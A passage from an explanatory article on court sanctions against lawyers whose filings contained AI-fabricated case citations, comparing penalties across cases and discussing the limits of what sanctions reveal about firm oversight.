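| *Ayinde* (England, 2025) | Disputed; the barrister denied it | Barrister and law centre: £2,000 each; barrister and solicitor referred to regulators | Nobody faced contempt proceedings |
| *Al-Haroun* (England, 2025) | The client | Solicitor referred to the SRA | The client |
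| *Lacey* (California, 2025) | A lawyer at the first firm | Both firms: $31,100 in total | All the individual lawyers |
| *Johnson* (Alabama, 2025) | A supervising partner | That partner, the drafter and the head of the group: reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar | The firm and two lawyers who took no part |
| *Lexos* (Kansas, 2026) | An outside lawyer | That lawyer: $5,000; two who had not read the briefs: $3,000 each; local lawyer: $1,000 | The associate, who was admonished but not fined |
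| Delaware federal court (2026) | Not reported | Two lawyers: $3,000 sanctions | The local lawyer |
| *Leiske* (Delaware, 2026) | The lawyer who signed | That lawyer: $2,500 | The firm and the people who checked the citations |

The American lawyers who signed false citations had all broken a duty, even if they had trusted a colleague, but that trust sometimes reduced the penalty. The Kansas lawyer who used ChatGPT paid the most. Robinson cited a Wyoming case with a similar pattern, in which the drafter paid $3,000 and the other signers paid $1,000 each. But in an Oklahoma case she cited, a lawyer who had not signed paid $2,000, twice as much as one who had signed without reviewing the document.

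Admitting fault also mattered. The local lawyer in Kansas paid $2,000 less than the two who had not read the briefs. He had at least read them, but Robinson also credited him for accepting his duty and deciding not to act as local counsel for a year. The other two argued that they should not be punished, because their firm banned AI and they had no reason to suspect that their co-counsel had used it.

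A quick correction helped only if it was complete. In *Leiske* the lawyer filed a corrected brief the day after the other side reported the errors. He removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. He then complained that the other side had not raised the errors with him privately. Will thought this response had compounded the problem. The lawyers in *Lacey* also resubmitted a half-corrected brief, and Wilner suggested that this was perhaps the worst thing they had done. Anyone who learns that two citations from one source are false should recheck everything else from that source, even if it means asking for another day.

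A false explanation can be worse than the original mistake. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who said that fabricated quotations appeared in his filing because he had submitted a draft by accident. He did not disclose that the quotations came from AI. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of honesty to the court.

None of the lawyers in *Lacey*, *Johnson* and *Lexos* told colleagues about their AI use, so it is harder to tell how much a lawyer would gain by disclosing it at the start. Disclosure would probably have reduced their blame and increased the blame on anyone who ignored the warning.

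Two other arguments failed. Lawyers in both *Lacey* and *Johnson* pointed out that real cases supported much the same legal points as the invented ones. Wilner and Manasco gave them no credit for this, and Manasco called it "pure luck". The Kansas lawyer who used ChatGPT had been caring for two dying relatives. Robinson was sympathetic, but noted that he could have asked for more time or for help from his colleagues.

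### What sanctions cannot show

Courts can only punish errors that someone finds, and that depends partly on chance. Wilner happened to look up the cases in *Lacey*. In Kansas, the opposing lawyers reported the false citations soon after the briefs arrived, but Robinson did not learn of them until months later because nothing in the court's list of filings pointed to the accusation. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Choe-Groves describes a patent case in which a lawyer told the court about his own AI errors, which might not have appeared in the record if he had been less honest.

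These rulings don't record successful checks either. Suppose associates at many firms write 1,000 drafts with one false citation each, partners catch 900 of them, and courts notice 60 of the other 100. All 60 rulings will describe a partner who missed the error. Someone who read only the rulings might conclude that partner review is useless, even though it caught 90% of the errors.

The rulings also mostly concern citations to cases that do not exist, a mistake a judge can prove by searching for the case. If an AI system misses the manager's email about later deliveries and the company loses its claim, there may be no false statement for anyone to punish. The same is true of bad advice that a client follows and never questions. A firm that designed its oversight only to avoid sanctions would check its citations carefully and might neglect errors that cost its clients much more.

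The rulings also don't show which penalties work. Verifying thirty citations takes five hours, or $1,500 at $300 an hour. For a lawyer considering only money, the check would be worthwhile only if skipping it carried more than a 30% chance of a $5,000 fine. Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their clients, but Manasco thought fines and embarrassment were plainly not enough, since there were already so many similar cases to cite. Removing lawyers from a case hurts them more. Even so, the Alabama attorney general's office told Manasco at the hearing that the head of the practice group remained its "counsel of choice".
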